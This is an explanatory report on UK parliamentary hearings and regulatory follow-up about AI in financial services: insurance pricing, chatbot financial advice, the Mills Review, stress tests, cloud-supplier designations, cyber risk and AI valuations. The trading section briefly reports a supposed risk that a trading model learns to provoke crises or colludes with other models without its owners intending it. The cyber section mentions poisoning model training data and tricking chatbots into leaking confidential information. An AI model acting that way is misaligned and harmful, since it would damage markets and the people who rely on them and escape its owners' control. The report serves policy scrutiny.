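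Bobby Dean gave the example of life insurance that costs more when the customer walks less. Geale told the Treasury Committee that insurers would have to explain such terms at the start, and that customers could choose a policy without them. But if the data became so strong that people from certain communities risked exclusion, Geale said, "that is a social policy question". The FCA could not force insurers to offer cover, but it could raise the matter in its regular contact with government or in its report on risks outside its remit.

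He also cited FCA research on insurance that found no evidence of systemic bias, and said more work on AI and insurers' pricing was likely in 2026. That research does not show whether customers can afford insurance, because unbiased prices can still be too high for some of them.

When the MPs put the social policy question to the minister, she largely referred it back to the regulators. Rigby told the Treasury Committee that she was "not overly concerned" for now, because the government was in regular contact with the FCA and had the Duty and the senior managers regime. She also cited the Equality Act, which bars insurers from discriminating on grounds such as ethnicity but allows it on some others. Hillier warned that if the government later wanted insurers to pool risks again, the data about individuals would already exist and would be hard to remove. Rigby answered that the authorities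 regularly looked for emerging risks. Geale was right that a regulator should not decide alone how far the healthy ought to subsidise the sick, but nobody in the hearings accepted that the decision was theirs.

### Financial advice from general chatbots

The Duty binds only firms that the FCA regulates. Jim Dickson told Rigby that people were getting financial advice from ChatGPT, and that anyone else giving it would need a licence. The law has no specific exemption for chatbots. As Mills explains, a business needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising on investments, in relation to a specified product and "by way of business". It is unclear when the owner of a general-purpose chatbot meets those tests, since it sells a subscription for help with many subjects, including pensions.

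Rigby said the FCA was looking at the issue. Catherine McCloskey, one of her officials, told the Treasury Committee that the first step was to make people aware that such answers are not regulated advice and do not carry its protections. The second, she said, was to let regulated firms build their own AI services, helped by "targeted support", a new category in which a firm makes recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics.

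Warnings have limited effect on people who already trust the product. Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 consumers for the Mills Review in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Mills reports that about 26% trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realised they would have no formal route to redress. Going to court may not help much either. Wachter had told the MPs that people who lose money by investing on bad advice usually cannot recover it, because the law treats it as purely economic loss.

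Regulation may be pushing customers towards unregulated chatbots. The bank chatbot that Rusu described to MPs would decline questions about a customer's personal situation, but the customer can get an answer from a general chatbot. Regulated firms complained to Mills about this. But only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the alternative to a chatbot is no adviser, and strict licensing could take away help that is often useful.

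Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing, within three to six months, how people use these tools and whether the boundary of regulation still makes sense. Six months from publication is 6 January 2027. Depending on what it finds, the FCA could amend its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary or change nothing. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that the regulator was considering whether such tools should come under its oversight.

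### The call for guidance and the Mills Review

In its January 2026 report, the Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The Committee did not ask for a new regime. In its April reply, the FCA defended the existing rules.

By then Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, had already begun his study. The paper that launched it, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), came out a week after the MPs' report. It repeated that the FCA planned no extra regulations for AI, and said it would be premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. Mills had led the FCA's work on the Consumer Duty, so it was no surprise that he concluded in July that the framework was sound. His account of where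 it would come under strain is more informative. He distinguishes five roles a person can have, from using AI as a tool to watching it act, and assesses each set of rules against them.

| Role of the human | Senior managers regime | Consumer Duty | Boundary of FCA regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: uses AI as a tool | effective | effective | effective |
| Collaborator: works together with AI | effective | effective | more complex |
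| Consultant: AI recommends, the human decides | effective, but people may need to challenge the AI | effective, with questions about fair value | pressure emerging |
| Approver: AI prepares, the human authorises | more complex | more complex | under pressure |
| Observer: AI acts within limits, the human monitors | under pressure | under pressure | possible mismatch |

Most of the strain on the senior managers regime and the Duty is still to come, because hardly any firms in the 2026 survey had agents that could act with little human involvement. The boundary of regulation comes under pressure sooner, when an AI recommends a product and a person decides, and general chatbots already make this possible. This suggests that the witnesses had a stronger case on the rules for regulated firms than on who should have to follow them.

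Mills largely agreed with the MPs on guidance. No firm that responded wanted to change the accountability model, but respondents wanted to know what "reasonable steps" meant for more autonomous systems. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how both sets of rules apply, and that firms keep testing AI after launch. He set no deadline and left the decisions to the FCA's Board and executives. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* quoted Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, welcoming the review as support for the current approach, which he called "critical" to keeping pace with change. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) told clients to expect both sets of rules to stay as they were, with clarification for autonomous AI and a publication on good and poor practice later in the year.

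That publication came in October, and the FCA followed it in November with its collection of real cases and its expectations for AI agents. As of early December 2026, these were the FCA's main practical guidance for firms on AI. A head of lending can learn from the examples what other firms did well or badly, but she still has to judge how much assurance is enough for her own model. The second half of the MPs' request was about that level of assurance.

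## Risks to financial stability and reliance on technology suppliers

The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty deal with one firm at a time. A financial system can still fail when each firm in it manages its own risks well, because many firms may respond to the same shock in the same way. Looking for such dangers is the job of the FPC, which set out its view of AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) in April 2025, six months before Jonathan Hall appeared before the MPs. It had four areas of concern:

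- Banks and insurers may use AI for core decisions such as lending. If many lenders build on the same component and it contains an error, they will misprice the same risks and may all cut back when the losses arrive.
- Traders and investors may use AI in ways that lead them to hold similar positions and sell at the same time.
- Many firms may depend on a few AI suppliers, so that one outage interrupts payments or other vital services across the sector.
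- Attackers may use AI against financial firms, and the firms' own AI may give them new ways in.

Hillier asked Hall whether the FPC was likely to recommend new powers to regulate AI. Hall told the Treasury Committee that it was too early, because "we do not think that there is a systemic risk" from the AI already adopted. The FPC took much the same view of generative AI and agents in April 2026, though Breeden told the MPs that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By the autumn the FPC thought the chance of linked shocks had risen and flagged AI as one of the risks, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

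Hall's judgement was reasonable on the evidence he had, but that evidence is thinner than the evidence on older risks. The FPC relies on the AI survey, conversations with market participants, supervisors' reports and market data. The Bank of England acknowledged that AI is hard to monitor in this way because firms use it inside their own processes, and its effects may not show up in market prices or measures of firms' resilience.

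### Two ways AI trading could fail

John Grady asked whether autonomous AI trading was a concern. Hall expected firms that trade at high speed using mathematical models to be among the first to adopt new AI, and told the Treasury Committee about two dangers.

In one scenario, an AI model proves very good at valuing assets, so the firms using it make money and gain market share. Their competitors copy them or stop trading. Prices become more accurate, but the market comes to depend on one kind of model, and then an unexpected shock hits.

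Hall drew a parallel with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet that prices would return to the fair values estimated by its models. In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, Russia defaulted and prices moved further from those values. Hall said that LTCM's model "did not become wrong", but that the fund had taken far too much risk to survive until prices returned to them.

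Borrowing can turn a small fall in prices into large forced sales. Suppose a fund has invested £1 billion of its own money and £24 billion of borrowed money. A 2% fall in prices costs it £500 million, or half its capital. To restore its original ratio of debt to capital, it has to sell £12 billion of assets. One fund may find buyers for that. But if twenty funds follow the same model, they all sell the same assets at once, and the traders who would have disagreed and bought them have already left the market. Prices then fall further, which forces another round of sales.

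The other danger is a model with a flaw that nobody notices until conditions change. A model might learn from twenty years of data that government bonds rise whenever shares fall, and treat a portfolio of both as safe. If inflation then pushes both down, the bonds add to the firm's losses instead of offsetting them. To deal with this danger, Hall relied on the same checks and kill switches that he recommended for any model nobody fully understands, and he held the model's managers responsible for them.

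The existing rules deal with flaws in a firm's model much better than with the risk of many firms relying on the same model. A senior manager can test a model for flaws and be held accountable for failing to. But if every firm picks the same model because it is the best available, the market can become fragile even if every manager has taken reasonable steps. Only an authority that can see the whole market can notice this, and Hall said that concentration and diversity were "quite hard for us to monitor".

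The FPC also considered whether a trading model might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely, or whether models might collude without their owners intending it. But AI could also help firms manage their borrowing better, and investment managers could use it to offer clients more varied portfolios, which would make herding less likely.

It is unclear how soon any of this might happen. In April 2025 the Bank of England found no sign that autonomous AI trading models were widely used, and few firms in the 2026 survey expected to let agents execute trades within a year. However, the survey figures are counts of firms, and a few large trading firms can account for much of a market.

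### Stress tests

A stress test works out how firms or markets would cope with a specified severe shock. When Grady asked about contingency planning for an AI-driven crash, Hall pointed to the Bank's first system-wide test. That test was not about AI, but it explored what happens across the whole market when indebted firms have to sell at the same time. A market crowded with similar AI models would fail in the same way, so Hall had good reason to think the Bank could run the exercise again with an AI scenario.

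He told the Treasury Committee that this could happen as the risks evolved and "we are able to think of a scenario". Thinking of one is difficult because a firm that has handed the decision to a model may not know what the model would do in new conditions, whereas a trading desk can tell the Bank roughly what it would do if bond prices fell by a tenth.

A separate test covers cyber and operational failures. It starts with a service already down and checks whether firms' back-ups are ready and can handle the volume of work. It also brings firms together because, as Hall explained, each tends to choose what is best for itself rather than for the system. For example, a bank may be content to stay disconnected until it is certain its systems are clean, while other banks wait for its payments.

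The Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. In her reply of 1 April, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a dedicated one. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and core financial markets, so that its wider stress tests would take them into account. This analysis helps the Bank choose its assumptions, but the MPs had asked for tests that would prepare firms.

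Breeden also described work with other countries' authorities on simulating AI agents that trade with each other. Researchers can use such a simulation to test when the agents start to herd and whether giving them different objectives prevents it. This is a promising answer to the problem of choosing a scenario, because researchers don't have to guess the agents' behaviour in advance. How good the results are will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that trading firms build and keep secret.

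Breeden gave no date for any of this. Preparation for cyber-attacks was further advanced. A taskforce of authorities and industry had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, and the Bank was working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. The FPC had also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The survey that followed in the summer measured how many firms used agents, which helps in designing a test but cannot show how firms would cope with a shock.

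### Dependence on a few suppliers

Hall told the MPs that the top three suppliers to financial firms had a combined share of almost 75% in cloud computing, 45% in AI models and about 30% in data. These figures are close to those in the 2024 survey, which were 73%, 44% and 33%. The survey measured shares of the suppliers that firms named, not shares of spending. Hillier later told Rigby that the top three provided 73% of cloud services in the UK, but the survey figure covers only the firms that responded.

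Bobby Dean was worried that the main suppliers were American, and that a US president might use them to apply economic pressure. Tom Mutton told the Treasury Committee that a supplier's location mattered less than its importance to the UK. He added that a firm cannot easily separate an AI model from the cloud service it runs on, since the two tend to be sold together. John Glen asked how realistic a home-grown alternative was, and Jessica Rusu replied, "I do not know that I have an answer to that." She recommended using more than one supplier. That protects a firm against an outage at one of them, but less so against political pressure if they are all American.

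David Geale said that outside suppliers had caused around 38% of recent outages. Firms have since come to rely on these suppliers for more important work. Wraight reports that by 2026, 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material included third-party AI.

The authorities' main tool is the critical third parties regime. The FPC concluded in 2021 that dependence on suppliers was a material risk and asked for new powers. Parliament granted them in 2023, the regulators published their rules in November 2024, and the regime took effect on 1 January 2025.

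The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure, or disruption to its services, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. James Fairburn, one of Rigby's officials, explained the published process to the Treasury Committee. After the regulators recommend a supplier, they and the Treasury discuss the case with it and invite formal representations. If the Treasury decides to go ahead, it tells the supplier which of its services the regime will cover and lays a legal instrument before Parliament. Fairburn expected the process to take about six months from the start of the discussions.

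Designation allows the regulators to demand information about those services, assess the supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules. The supplier has to test its resilience and assess itself regularly, according to Tech Monitor. The rest of its business stays outside the regime, and banks are still responsible for managing their dependence on it.

### From the Amazon outage to the first designations

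On 20 October 2025, five days after the regulators' hearing, Amazon Web Services had an outage that stopped customers from reaching at least one UK bank and affected the tax authority, HMRC. Dean said the fault was on a server in northern Virginia. Hillier wrote to Rigby the same day.

At the hearing on 4 November, Rigby confirmed to the Treasury Committee that the Treasury had not designated anyone. Dean pointed out Amazon and Google had both told the MPs they expected to be designated. "They are waiting to be placed on to this regime ..." he said. Rigby replied that the authorities had activated their usual response to the outage, and that she suspected there would be designations within a year.

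Dame Harriett Baldwin asked whether the Treasury could start the process itself. Fairburn said that it first needed a recommendation from the regulators. Later in the session, Hillier told him that the Act required the Treasury to consult but didn't prevent it from starting a designation. Fairburn answered, "We should check." Hillier was right. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* page, the Treasury generally acts on recommendations but may designate without one. Fairburn had described the Treasury's usual practice as a legal requirement, which made the regulators look more responsible for the delay than they were.

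Rigby said in a follow-up letter on 13 November that the first designations would come within 12 months. Five days later, EU regulators designated 19 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, under a law that, like the UK regime, had applied since January 2025 (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). This makes it hard to blame the UK's delay on difficulty identifying the suppliers.

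The Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* sets out that the Treasury designated four cloud companies, subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under the regime on 13 July 2026. This was eight months after Rigby's letter and just over 18 months after the regime began, and Rachel Blake had by then succeeded Rigby as Economic Secretary. The MPs' pressure may have helped, but it was not the only cause, since the Bank had noted in December 2025 that officials were already gathering evidence.

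The Treasury designated five more firms in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Rigby's forecast was therefore correct, and the Treasury met the cloud part of the Committee's recommendation months before the deadline. It is less clear whether it met the AI part, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services, but the July announcement described them as cloud providers. Breeden had told the MPs that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its AI services would threaten financial stability.

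The oversight is new, and on 24 November the regulators were still seeking views, by 19 January 2027, on how to recover its cost (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). Designation can make an outage rarer or shorter, but it does not reduce the number of firms that depend on the same supplier. A bank without a working back-up will still stop operating if its cloud provider fails.

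### Cyber-attacks

Baldwin asked the regulators how much AI increased the danger of criminals getting into financial systems. Rusu told the Treasury Committee that AI increased the speed, volume and sophistication of attacks, such as deepfakes and phishing. She said the improvements she had seen in security software as of October 2025 were incremental, so she "would not say it is a massive step change" in the technology for defending systems.

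In April 2025, the Bank of England had already raised the possibility of an arms race between financial firms and attackers, and was unsure which side AI would help more. Firms can use AI to recognise malicious software, while attackers can use it to make fraud more convincing. Attackers can also target firms' own models by corrupting the data a model learns from or tricking a chatbot into revealing confidential information.

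An attack on one firm can threaten the whole financial system if it spreads. If many large banks use the same model, attackers who find a weakness in it can exploit that weakness at all of them, and customers may lose confidence even in banks that are unaffected. Recent ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment, had not threatened financial stability, but the FPC thought they showed how disruption at one firm can spread to others.

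In April 2026 Breeden told the MPs that the Bank was working with the UK government's AI Security Institute on the risks from advanced AI agents and with the G7 on cyber-security. According to a Chinese news summary, CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), the Bank used its November 2026 financial stability report to name frontier AI models as an important cyber risk and to warn against relying too heavily on a single cloud provider. The warning is in line with Mutton's evidence that operational and cyber risks were becoming as important as conventional financial ones.

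### AI share prices and borrowing

When Baldwin asked about the FPC's recent warning on the value of AI companies' shares, Hall told the Treasury Committee that its members had spent a long time on hypothetical risks from AI use, but "the imminent potential risk is from valuations". He said prices were high because investors expected the companies' revenues to keep growing fast, and that the growth so far was real. If growth fell short, losses would spread widely, because so much of the market's value depended on AI, including the shares of chip makers and energy producers. He stressed that the FPC was not trying to predict when this might happen.

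At that time the companies were paying for most of their data centres out of profits and money from shareholders. Borrowing has since become more important, so lenders could now bear some of the losses. Suppose a company spends £10 billion on data centres that turn out to be worth £6 billion. If it used its own money, its shareholders lose £4 billion. If it set up a separate business that borrowed £8 billion, the shareholders lose the £2 billion they put in and the lenders lose the other £2 billion. Those lenders may be banks, insurers or pension funds, and they may respond by lending less to everyone else.

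The Bank estimated in November 2026 that AI-related bond issues by the largest cloud companies would more than double that year to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). It also found that the financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque. Share prices had fallen recently, but the Bank still thought they looked high on some measures.

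Hall was right to treat valuations as a more immediate concern than autonomous trading, even though the severe correction he worried about had not happened by the time of the Bank's report. He discussed debt less, which now creates more ways for a fall in AI shares to spread to the rest of the financial system.

Rules on how financial firms use AI, technology-neutral or otherwise, would do little about this. Banks rely instead on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. In the autumn the FPC kept a buffer, an extra capital requirement for such shocks, at 2%. But CFi.CN reports that the Bank plans to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks, while making resilience to a change in sentiment about AI one of its priorities. Lower requirements would let those banks lend more, but could leave them with less to absorb losses if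 AI borrowers default.
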